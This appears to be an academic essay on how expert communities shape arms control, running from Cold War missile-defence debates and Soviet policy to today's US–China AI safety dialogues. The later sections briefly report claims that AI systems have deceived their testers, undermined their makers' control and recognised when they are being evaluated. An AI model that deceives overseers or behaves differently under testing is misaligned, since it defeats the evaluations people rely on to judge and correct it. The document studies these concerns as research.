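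Politicians mostly ignored these distinctions. Henry Jackson, the Senate's strongest supporter of Safeguard, put the analysis into the Congressional Record. Donald Rumsfeld, then on Nixon's staff, wrote to ORSA that it had performed "a magnificent service". Robert Machol, the society's president at the time, nevertheless later judged the Senate debate beneficial (Machol (1982), in *The ORSA Guidelines Report*).

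### What the dispute says about shared tests

Wohlstetter and Rathjens both wanted American missiles to survive an attack, and both accepted the same mathematics, but they had no agreed way to choose between guesses about Soviet engineering. In Haas's terms, they shared an important causal belief but not the notions of validity they needed to apply it. Haas expects experts to withdraw their advice when their own tests can't resolve a conflict, but neither side in this dispute did.

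The most useful letter came from Philip Morse, the first president of ORSA, who had directed the American navy's operations research in the Second World War. His wartime group learned that weapons usually worked about a third as well in battle as their designers had promised. Its predictions could be wrong by a factor of ten until it corrected its assumptions with combat data, and no such data existed for a nuclear attack. Morse concluded that choosing assumptions was a matter of experience and judgement and that "it shouldn't be called science", and he would not have called an opponent unscientific for judging differently.

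If Morse was right, ORSA was trying to use professional standards to settle a question they could not settle. A defender of Haas could still say that the two sides belonged to different communities with different tests. But Haas lets each community set its own tests, so both sides could have passed theirs and given the Senate opposite advice. The senators would then have had to choose on other grounds, such as whom they trusted or what they already wanted.

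### Who paid for the theory

*Strange stability* (Wilson, 2025) looks at what the advisers stood to gain. In the Harvard Gazette interview about the book, Wilson says strategists were already talking about protecting retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability. They later applied the idea of stability flexibly, and sometimes inconsistently, to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He rejects the usual story that strategists discovered the theory of stability and then derived policies from it.

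Wilson thinks those reasons came largely from the advisers' institutions, including successful weapons contractors. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book *Strange Stability*, the people who advised the government and warned the public were also developing the weapons. In Wilson's account, whatever the advisers said about a particular weapon, they always argued for more research and development. He calls this the "doctrine of development without deployment". Matias (2026) quotes the phrase in *Strange Stability*, an essay comparing the scientists' warnings of 1968 with today's warnings about AI.

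This fits the generals' dislike of the theory and the scientists' opposition to Safeguard better than a simpler story about interests does. A laboratory can benefit from a weapon that nobody deploys, as long as the research continues. Garwin's letter reports, for example, that the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and others opposed an expanded Safeguard as a defence for Minuteman but said that a cheaper system designed for the purpose would be possible.

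The same example also shows why motives are difficult to establish. Garwin adds that the Pentagon later came to agree with Panofsky, so the advice may just have been good. Someone with no contracts could have believed that Safeguard was a poor design and that research on a better one was prudent. The best evidence for Wilson would be advisers who changed their arguments when their funding changed, or a consistent difference between scientists with contracts and equally qualified scientists without them. The publisher's description of *Strange Stability*, on Foyles' page for the book, mentions something close to this when it describes advisers who opposed missile development in public while supporting generous funding for it in private.

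Wilson's case is perhaps stronger on disarmament. Arms controllers argued that nobody could verify it, and that in a disarmed world the first country to rearm would gain a dangerous advantage. Both arguments are serious, since people would still know how to build the bomb. But Wilson notes that they also suited military research organisations, which disarmament would have closed. Advisers who depended on those organisations had little reason to look hard for a way to verify disarmament. Wilson thinks that some of the scientists served those organisations' interests without realising it.

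### Physicists and programmers

Experts' disciplines, as well as their funding, affect what they notice. In *Arguments that Count* (2013), the historian Rebecca Slayton compares how physicists and computer experts judged missile defence. Physicists could calculate how a light decoy would travel through space beside a real warhead, or how a nuclear explosion would blind a radar. They made these arguments using established rules and equations that officials respected.

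Computer experts saw a different weakness in missile defence, which needed a very large program that had to work the first time, in a battle nobody could rehearse. In the 1960s, programming had few agreed principles from which to show that such a program would probably fail. People who had written large programs knew how often they went wrong, but struggled to turn that experience into an argument that carried authority in Washington. As the study of software matured, their objections gained weight and became prominent in the 1980s debate over Ronald Reagan's plan for a much larger defence.

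Unreliable software was no less a problem in 1969 than in 1985, but by 1985 the people who could explain it had more standing. A government's assessment of whether a weapon will work therefore depends on which disciplines are already recognized, and physicists may agree among themselves while overlooking a fault that lies outside physics.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, gives a more general account of this, which she calls co-production. People's knowledge of the world and the institutions they use to govern it develop together, so neither simply causes the other. The arms talks of the early 1970s can illustrate the idea. Satellites could count silos, so negotiators limited launchers. Officials then came to describe the balance of power largely by the numbers they had agreed to count, and the treaties influenced which knowledge people went on to collect.

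Jasanoff's idea that knowledge and political order always develop together is broader than Karen Litfin's argument about the framing of ozone science. It is also harder to test, because it is difficult to say what evidence would count against it. Comparisons between countries do lend it support. British and American regulators, for example, reached opposite conclusions from much the same studies about whether the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin cause cancer. Haas cites this case himself and concedes that states often respond differently to the same agreed evidence.

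### Rule by experts

Voters have reason to object to technical advice that contains hidden political choices, even when the advice is good. Haas acknowledges that critics have long feared that giving decisions to specialists takes power away from the public. Some, including Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, thought that societies which defer to specialists eventually ask only how to do things efficiently, not whether to do them. Others object on more practical grounds that advisers from one discipline tend to give bad advice about problems that involve several disciplines.

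Nuclear strategy was especially open to this objection because the public could not easily challenge calculations that depended on classified estimates of Soviet missiles. And if experts dismissed disarmament as naive when deciding which options deserved study, voters never had a real chance to choose it.

Yet in 1969 disagreement among experts gave elected politicians more control. The scientists who testified against Safeguard made public an argument that officials would otherwise have had among themselves, and the Senate came within a vote of stopping the programme. A united community would have been more persuasive, as Cross predicts, but it would have left the senators with less to decide. Morse thought members of Congress were as able as any technical expert to judge their advisers' experience and realism. He was probably right, provided members can hear from both sides and the experts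 say which of their assumptions are guesses.

### How Haas answers

Haas accepts that experts, like everyone else, see the world through ideas they did not invent, and that funding agencies and career prospects influence what they study. He even says that an epistemic community supplies agreement but not necessarily truth. But he denies that all technical advice has the same bias, that every discipline is equally affected, or that a bias must last for ever. He thinks that, over time, contending groups can test each other's claims and move towards a common view.

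Ecology is one of Haas's examples. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had argued that modern societies favour centralised knowledge that helps them control things. Haas replies that governments had increasingly adopted ecological ideas that did not fit this description, which would be hard to explain if society's needs simply dictated what experts believed.

His examples of correction are less convincing. He says that social pressure eventually stopped both Nazi medicine and the false biology of Trofim Lysenko, which Soviet leaders imposed on their scientists. But it took a military defeat to end Nazi medicine, and Lysenko's biology lasted for about three decades. Neither case suggests that experts reliably correct themselves while a government rewards their mistakes.

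Haas's reply is persuasive where evidence keeps accumulating, as it did for the ozone layer, but weaker for nuclear war, where the decisive evidence never came. Engineers could still find out whether a radar worked, and intelligence agencies could eventually learn what an SS-9 carried. But nobody could check in the same way whether Soviet leaders would be tempted to strike first, and the theory of stability depended on the answer.

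## Whether expert ideas moved Soviet policy and lasted

Adler claims that the American theory of arms control spread to Moscow and helped persuade Soviet leaders to limit missile defences. He also claims that such shared understandings outlast the political quarrels around them. Soviet history can be used to test both claims. If power and interest explain the treaties instead, Moscow would have signed because the terms suited it, and either government would leave once they no longer did.

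### The Russian word for control

In November 1958, delegations from five Western and five communist countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western experts wanted to talk about ways of watching airfields and missile sites, while the Soviet side wanted to talk about troop cuts and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The conference ended in December without agreement. Johan Holst, a Norwegian strategist whom Adler cites in *The emergence of cooperation*, noticed that the Westerners often thought they "should be able to convince the Easterners by logical argument".

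The theory's name was another obstacle in the Soviet Union. In Russian, *kontrol* means only checking, counting or verification, as Encyclopedia.com's article *Arms Control* explains, so "arms control" sounded like a plan to inspect weapons and leave them in place. Soviet diplomats had called for broad disarmament since 1922, although Lenin had thought it a pacifist illusion. They also had a practical reason to dislike inspection, because secrecy concealed how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had around 1960.

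RAND analysts who studied Soviet military writing in the early 1960s concluded that the technical approach to arms control did not interest Soviet planners. The American specialist James Dougherty saw some change after the Cuban missile crisis, when Haas would expect leaders to start listening to experts.

### Persuading the scientists

Adler's account of how ideas spread depends heavily on unofficial talks between experts who do not negotiate for their governments, often called Track II. The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs, began in 1957. The Dartmouth conferences, first held at Dartmouth College, followed soon after. From 1965 to 1975 a smaller Soviet-American group met under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist.

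The Soviet scientists who attended did not at first believe in mutual vulnerability. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, introducing *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues 2019), reports that the Americans had to work hard to persuade them that limits on missile defence would preserve each side's ability to retaliate. In early 1964 Jack Ruina, a former Pentagon research official, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, was deeply sceptical. Later that year, after smaller meetings, two Americans who had spoken to him before thought he had become more sympathetic.

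This is good evidence of persuasion, since the change came soon after the argument and the meetings. It is less clear which argument changed his mind. The physicist Frank von Hippel reports in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that in the 1964 conversations the Americans argued that missile defences would not work against a determined adversary. A Soviet scientist could accept this engineering claim and conclude that missile defence was a waste of money, without believing that a working defence would make war more likely.

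The Soviet government may have learned the American theory even if its scientists never passed it on. Richard Garwin, a member of Doty's group, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that the Russians sometimes left the Americans alone in the meeting room in Moscow, assuring them that no word would be missed. The Americans took this to mean that someone was recording them.

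### Lunch at Glassboro

Robert McNamara made the case against missile defence to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, over lunch on 23 June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the talk. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), Soviet leaders were baffled by the idea that limiting a defence could be good. The journal attributes this to the armed forces keeping nuclear doctrine to themselves, which meant the party's leaders had probably never heard anyone explain in detail how defences affect deterrence.

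Kosygin seems better informed in the American record of the talks, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, which Benjamin Read probably compiled early in 1968. Three months before the summit, Kosygin had told President Johnson that he was ready to discuss missile defence. He arrived annoyed by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, a premise on which the experts' case against missile defence depended. Kosygin considered this a "commercial approach" to the problem and said he was still shocked by it.

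Kosygin also objected, reasonably, that offensive weapons were the main cause of tension and that mankind would gain little if the two countries gave up their defences and kept building missiles. He said he would agree with McNamara if they considered offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara answered that he was proposing exactly that. Johnson then asked repeatedly when and where their representatives could meet, and Kosygin replied that Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

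So Glassboro is poor evidence that a lecture changed anyone's mind, but it shows how far Soviet policy later moved. In December 1970, Soviet negotiators proposed an agreement on missile defences alone, which Kosygin had called pointless three and a half years earlier.

### What else could have changed Moscow's mind

Adler himself lists other reasons for the change, including the American lead in technology, the wish to secure parity, and cost. Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) adds the memory of the Second World War, which made Soviet leaders afraid of another one. They had worried about cost for years. Khrushchev remarked in 1960 that "missiles are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them."

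Any of three beliefs could have led Soviet leaders to sign the 1972 treaty. They may have accepted the American experts' theory of stability. They may have decided that their own defence did not work, in which case they gave up little by limiting it. Or they may have feared that an American defence would work and wanted to stop it. The last two explanations do not depend on the experts' theory. By 1970 the Soviet Union had built only about half the interceptor launchers it had planned around Moscow, which suggests that it was losing confidence in the system before the treaty required it to stop.

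The Soviet armed forces are the hardest part of the case for Adler to explain. For much of the 1960s they planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so their officers had little reason to adopt a theory meant to make striking first less tempting. Western analysts date the shift in their doctrine towards deterrence anywhere from 1964 to the end of 1966, so the early conversations about missile defence might have contributed. But much of the pressure for the change came from within the military. After 1972 the Soviet Union also deployed the SS-18 and SS-19, large missiles that could carry many warheads. The American government had left multiple warheads unrestricted too, so these deployments show only that the Soviet government followed the theory no more closely than the American government did.

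Some of the Soviet officials who began to use the language of stability in the late 1960s may have believed it. They also knew that Americans used it, and a government that wants an agreement has good reason to use terms the other side will recognise. I would conclude from the 1972 case only that American experts changed the views of some Soviet scientists and gave Soviet leaders another argument for a treaty they had several other reasons to want.

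### A closed state that could act quickly

The evidence is better for the 1980s, because more of the people involved have described what happened. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) argues that a centralised state is hard for outside ideas to enter but quick to act on them once its leader is convinced. In a more open state, experts and those who disagree with them can all reach officials easily.

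Evangelista's archival sources show how limited experts' access to Soviet policymaking was. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash, suggested a meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the test ban talks. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the party's Secretariat took up the question seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

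By the early 1980s a few Soviet scientists had much better access to the leadership. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy, had worked on lasers that interested the military, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, brought him into working groups that advised the Politburo. Velikhov also led a committee of scientists against the nuclear threat, and in 1983 the committee began talks with American physicists. For two years these contacts had little visible effect on Soviet nuclear testing.

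In August 1985, a few months after taking power, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who had helped found an international physicians' movement against nuclear war, had been urging such a step since 1984. The Reagan administration kept testing and suggested that the Soviet Union might secretly be testing too.

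In October 1985, on a bus in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that a private organisation could place seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to show that the tests had stopped. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had a similar plan and had described it to a member of Velikhov's committee. The group signed an agreement with Velikhov in May 1986. By July its seismologists had taken 20 tons of equipment to Kazakhstan and were sending back measurements.

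In 1963, Soviet resistance to monitoring on Soviet territory had helped keep underground tests out of the test ban. This time Moscow admitted foreign scientists within about two months of signing an agreement, over the objections of its own officers. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times before Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 probably influenced Gorbachev too, as Evangelista acknowledges.

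The moratorium by itself could have been propaganda, since it required little sacrifice and embarrassed Washington. The monitoring is harder to dismiss as propaganda. Paul Nitze thought Moscow accepted inspections because it had more to learn from them than the Americans did. Evangelista replies that in some of the most important cases, including visits to a disputed radar and a laser laboratory, the Soviet Union asked for no inspection in return.

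The measurements may have had more effect in Washington than in Moscow. Von Hippel remembers that they revived congressional interest in a test ban, and that Democrats in Congress then pressed two Republican presidents to join the moratorium. Cochran says a briefing on the work won over several moderate Democrats.

Quick access to a leader also meant that untested claims could reach him. In 1987 Velikhov told Gorbachev, before anyone had checked the idea, that instruments could detect nuclear warheads on ships from miles away. Gorbachev announced it as a breakthrough. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, recalls that weapons scientists wrote to Gorbachev that it couldn't work, but that officials kept the letter from him. When a joint team tested detectors on a Soviet cruiser in 1989, the one built by the idea's promoters failed. A different detector, carried by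 a helicopter, did pick up a warhead, but only from about 70 metres. Haas's experts are supposed to test their claims before giving advice, but here Gorbachev relied on a single trusted adviser who hadn't done so.

After 1989 Soviet politics became more open, and Evangelista found that the same scientists could campaign more freely but had less influence. Officers in the new parliament argued for more tests. Designers of missile defences could now look for allies in the United States, as supporters of disarmament had long done. Soviet testing did end, with the last test in October 1990, but by then much of the pressure to stop came from a mass protest movement in Kazakhstan. This before-and-after comparison is close to the one Haas recommends, and it suggests that the experts' influence had depended on having a leader who could overrule their opponents.

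### The argument from economic decline

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that material pressure influenced Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s much more than most scholars had thought. Western companies were spreading research and production across many countries. The Soviet bloc was largely shut out of this and fell further behind in technology while still paying for a huge army and an empire. On this view, new thinking and the advisers who offered it appealed to Soviet leaders because the old policy had become too expensive.

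Thomas Risse-Kappen had already given the main reply in *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994). Decline may explain why Moscow wanted change, but not why it chose the policies it did, some of which came from Western experts and politicians in contact with Soviet reformers. A declining power can instead become more aggressive, or cut its spending and keep its secrets.

Brooks and Wohlforth returned to that point in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, discussing the hard-line alternatives to Soviet retreat. If the Soviet Union could not afford any of them, persuasion explains little of the retreat. Evangelista's argument depends on a hard-line policy having been affordable, because *Unarmed Forces* concludes that outsiders sometimes played a crucial role in encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones.

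The Soviet response to Ronald Reagan's 1983 missile defence plan doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations. Velikhov's group argued that the Soviet Union need not build a matching system, because cheaper measures could defeat the American one. A government short of money would have welcomed this argument whoever made it. The seismic stations are more useful evidence, since letting Americans into Kazakhstan saved almost no money. But the stations were minor compared with the withdrawal of Soviet troops from Eastern Europe, where the economic explanation is much stronger.

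Brooks and Wohlforth's argument explains little about Soviet policy in 1972. The Soviet Union was then adding missiles faster than the United States, and although its leaders considered cost, they were not yet managing a retreat.

### What the archives can settle

Evangelista worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. Such records can show who attended a meeting, who approved the trip and what the travellers reported afterwards. They show that the Soviet leadership did not ignore unofficial dialogue.

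They are much less reliable as evidence of influence. In September 1972, four months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, Millionshchikov sent the Academy's leaders a report on fifteen years of Pugwash. He listed the treaty, SALT I, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the agreements that had grown out of its proposals. But he was asking the government to keep supporting Pugwash, so he had a strong reason to overstate its influence. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, names the privacy of the conferences as another obstacle to research.

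Interviews have a different weakness, which is that participants may not know where an idea came from, even one they carried out themselves. Nearly forty years later, von Hippel could not say whether Velikhov had thought of the seismic monitoring independently or had heard about Cochran's proposal from a colleague. Historians should therefore be careful about tracing ideas through the Politburo.

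The most useful document would be a record of Soviet leaders deciding, between 1968 and 1970, to seek limits on missile defence, including the reasons they gave one another. Even that might not end the argument, since Wohlforth thinks in *Ideology and the Cold War* that new evidence never settles such debates by itself, though it helps more when the rival explanations make sharply different predictions.

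### How long the understanding lasted

*Adler emergence of cooperation* (2008), a set of reading notes, quotes Adler's claim that common understandings "proved to be more lasting than disagreements over long-term goals". The record supported this claim when he published it in 1992. The ABM Treaty had survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. It had also survived a Soviet violation, when Moscow built an early-warning radar too far inland, near Krasnoyarsk. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

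The experts also kept to the understanding. After Reagan announced his plan, Velikhov and his colleagues wrote an open letter to American scientists. As von Hippel summarises it, they recalled the agreement that defences would only start another arms race, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. Americans had worked hard to teach the Soviets the case against defences in 1964, and now Soviet scientists were reminding them of it. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it had not changed its mind.

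After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories began joint projects, some of them to protect nuclear material from theft. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, found that experts defined the two countries' early interests in this work, and that contacts made before the end of the Cold War were among the main reasons for its first successes. The experts' influence later declined as Russian scientists lost their resources and bureaucratic interests widened existing divisions among the experts.

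The early success fits Haas's prediction that experts matter most in a crisis. But the United States was paying for much of the work and many Russian scientists badly needed money, so their cooperation is weak evidence of shared belief. The decline fits less well with his expectation that experts who gain a place in government will keep it. Their beliefs may have lasted, but had little effect once the experts lost their budgets and access.

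### The end of two treaties

In the 1990s US officials began to worry about missiles from North Korea, Iran and Iraq. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that President Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty to allow a limited defence, but the negotiations failed. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty the following June.

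American officials could say that they had not abandoned the theory, since a few interceptors meant for North Korea would not stop thousands of Russian warheads and the two countries were no longer enemies. But by the experts' reasoning, even a modest defence could weaken retaliation, and Russian planners could not be sure that the system would stay small.

START II also collapsed when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The American and Russian presidents had signed it in January 1993, and it would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, a measure that arms controllers' calculations had supported since the 1960s. Russia had made its ratification conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty, and it renounced START II the day after the American withdrawal took effect. The experts' idea had lasted long enough to be written into a treaty, twenty years late, but the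 ban never came into force.

The positions of the two governments on missile defence also followed their relative strength fairly closely:

| Period | Who was ahead | Soviet or Russian position | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Moscow in building, Washington in technology | Defences are not the problem | Limit them |
| 1972 | United States | Limit them | Limit them |
| 1983 | United States | Keep the treaty | Explore a large defence |
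| 2001–2002 | United States | Keep the treaty | Leave the treaty |

From 1972 onwards the weaker side always wanted limits, as an explanation based on interests would predict. The stronger side wanted them only in 1972, when the Senate was reluctant to pay for a defence and the arms controllers had allies in the administration. Adler could answer that the treaty still lasted thirty years, far longer than the decade or so for which Haas and Haas thought an order built on shared knowledge would be stable. That is a fair point, but for most of those years neither country had a workable nationwide defence, so neither gave up much by staying in the treaty.

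New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, which ended the exchange of data and any prospect of renewed inspections. Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

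Russia's promise in 2023 gives Adler some support, because Moscow apparently still saw value in limits while fighting a country that Washington was arming. But Russia had dropped the inspections and data exchanges, which supplied the kind of information Schelling had valued in 1960. The quarrel over Ukraine ended this verification even though both governments had specialists who understood the importance of that information.

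## The case that a cross-national AI safety community is forming

AI scientists have themselves cited the Cold War as a precedent. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They credited scientific and governmental coordination with helping to avert nuclear catastrophe, and wrote that humanity needed to coordinate again. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings much like Pugwash. Since October 2023, IDAIS participants have met near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and have issued a joint statement each time.

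### The names that recur

Haas advises researchers to find a community's members by looking for recurring names. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, which had 19, 24, 31 and 32 signatories respectively. Six people signed all four: the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers. Four more signed the last three: the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, the former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford.

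Many of the same people are involved in Singapore's efforts, where the government has twice gathered experts to agree on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of fourteen. Eight of them had signed at least one of those four IDAIS statements, and five work at institutions in China.

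By Cross's measures this group is cohesive, at least at its centre. But organisers choose whom to invite, and probably invite people who already agree with them. Yao's speeches in China count against the suspicion that the Chinese members sign abroad what foreigners want to hear. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him telling a large conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

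### Shared values

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and leading Chinese academics signed it. The statement was easy to sign because it doesn't specify a cause or a policy. Since almost everyone opposes extinction, agreeing with it does little to distinguish the signatories as a community.

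The signatories at the first IDAIS meeting, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford, called AI safety a global public good and wanted advances in safety shared widely, which would include sharing them with a rival's laboratories. Many officials in Washington and Beijing would object. The signatories' view resembles the arms controllers' belief that preventing war mattered more than gaining an advantage.

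Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese, with slightly different wording. The English text says "global public good", while the Chinese uses a phrase closer to "the common interest of the whole world". Two statements later, in Venice in 2024, the Chinese version used the usual Chinese term for a public good. The change is small, but it matters that the two sides' terms now correspond, because the Russian word *kontrol* once made "arms control" sound like mere inspection.

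### From "may escape" to "already"

The joint statements are the best evidence of shared causal beliefs, and their wording has changed over time. The London entry below follows the summary in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The entries omit the Venice statement because it dealt mainly with institutions.

| Meeting | Loss of control | Misuse |
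|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Future systems may escape human control altogether | Systems may soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and people easily bypass the safeguards |
| Beijing, 2024 | The risk could grow greatly as AI approaches or passes human intelligence | No system should substantially help anyone design such weapons, or be able to carry out very damaging cyberattacks by itself |
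| Shanghai, 2025 | Some systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control | Not the main subject |
| London, 2026 | A challenge still ahead, as systems become more autonomous | Within a year, people with little skill will have some of a state's ability to attack computer networks, with biological misuse not far behind |

In less than two years the signatories went from warning about future systems to describing existing ones. They explained the change by citing cases in which AI systems had deceived the people testing them. Haas would expect this of experts whose beliefs follow the evidence. But the evidence they cite has so far pointed towards greater danger, so nobody has seen whether they would soften their warnings if it pointed towards less.

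The signatories at the London meeting put cyberattacks first, perhaps because these had become the most urgent danger or because the signatories had learned that this was the danger governments would take seriously.

The Chinese text of 2023 is, if anything, firmer than the English. In the Chinese version the signatories believed that AI will pose an existential risk in the coming decades, whereas the English version has "may pose".

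They also partly agree about causes. In 2023 they blamed reckless competition and careless or malicious actors. In Beijing they drew five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks, or deceive its designers or regulators. The statement defines deception as leading them to misjudge whether a system might cross the other four lines, so a deceptive system makes tests for those four unreliable. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar worry in 1972, when they forbade either side to hide its missiles from the other's satellites.

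At least one prominent Chinese expert outside the IDAIS lists has made a similar causal claim. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned in July 2025 that people could lose control of systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

### Do their models have the same variables?

Haas's test of whether members' models match suited the arms controllers because they wrote down equations for how many warheads it took to destroy a silo. AI safety has few such equations, but a researcher could still run a version of the test.

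Before the next IDAIS meeting, a researcher could ask each participant, separately and in their own language, to diagram what would lead to a loss of control, with arrows showing which factors raise or lower others. The factors might include how well a system can tell that it is being tested, how hard companies are competing, and how much AI research is done by AI. American and Chinese AI researchers who had never attended would draw diagrams too. If there is a cross-national community, the American and Chinese participants' diagrams should resemble each other more than they resemble those of non-participants from their own countries. Repeating the exercise after the meeting would show whether the meetings create agreement or only gather people who already agree.

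Experts who pass the test might still give conflicting advice. Singer and colleagues describe a disagreement between Fu Ying and Bengio over open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio has warned that releasing very powerful models this way could be catastrophic. Fu grants that open-source models may be easier to misuse but thinks openness helps people find faults.

Suppose two experts count a model's harmful incidents per year as those from misuse plus those from undetected faults (the numbers here are invented). A closed model causes 20 incidents from misuse and 40 from faults, or 60 in all. Both experts expect release to raise misuse incidents to 50. One expects outside scrutiny to cut fault incidents to 5, which would lower the total to 55 and make release safer. The other expects scrutiny to cut them only to 20, which would raise the total to 70. They would give opposite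 advice despite using the same variables and equation, much as Rathjens and Wohlstetter did about Minuteman in 1969.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents collected in April 2024. They marked 430 passages about risks and remedies and judged how far the two countries' concepts matched. They found strong overlap on unreliable systems and on how little users are told about them, moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, and weak overlap on privacy.

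Some of the differences found between American and Chinese approaches concern the kind of variable Haas has in mind. The question in American documents was how much an AI system adds to what an attacker could already do with the internet. A test by a Chinese state-linked institute grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a system should not produce. A model that repeated textbook information about these chemicals could therefore fail the Chinese test and still pass the American one.

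Siddiqui and colleagues also found that American documents discussed self-replication and escape from human oversight far more than Chinese ones did. The IDAIS signatories therefore agree most firmly on a danger that the two countries' official and company documents agreed on less, which suggests that the signatories aren't simply repeating their governments' positions. But the comparison is weak evidence about experts as such, because it left out international declarations and think-tank reports and relied on two authors' judgement of what counts as overlap.

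### Agreeing on what counts as evidence

Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent people to the first Singapore meeting, in April 2025. The meeting produced a document that sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), counts 88 signatories to it from 11 countries. The 2026 version has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and about 70 institutions. They include staff from the same four American companies, from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but no American officials.

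The document began as a draft based on existing reports, which went to everyone attending and was revised over several rounds. This is a good way to find common ground, but it also tends to remove whatever people object to. The document covers only technical research, not policy, which no doubt made it easier to agree on. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) recommends talks between scientists partly because they can make the subject less political.

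Haas's third criterion, a shared notion of validity, requires agreement on what would count as an answer as well as on what to study. Casper and Mindermann's assessment of the tests themselves is more relevant here. They report that laboratory evaluations remain a poor guide to how AI systems behave in the real world. Some systems can tell when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to trust. The contributors therefore share a notion of validity in that they agree on how little the present tests can prove.

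They have also revised their advice. The 2026 version adds a fourth research area, helping society withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This is a modest example of experts learning from evidence, since they added an aim without having to give one up.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, has wider official support. According to Casper and Mindermann, 29 national governments back it. Chinese experts have helped with it from the start. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes safety discussions, was one of the writers. But the two documents are not independent, because the Singapore document drew on the report for research proposals, and Casper, Mindermann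 and Ng worked on both.

Joint testing would be stronger evidence, because testers have to agree on a procedure and accept the result. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. An international network of institutes also ran a pilot exercise with British and Singaporean software. Singapore has separately worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These exercises link the Americans and the Chinese only through Singapore.

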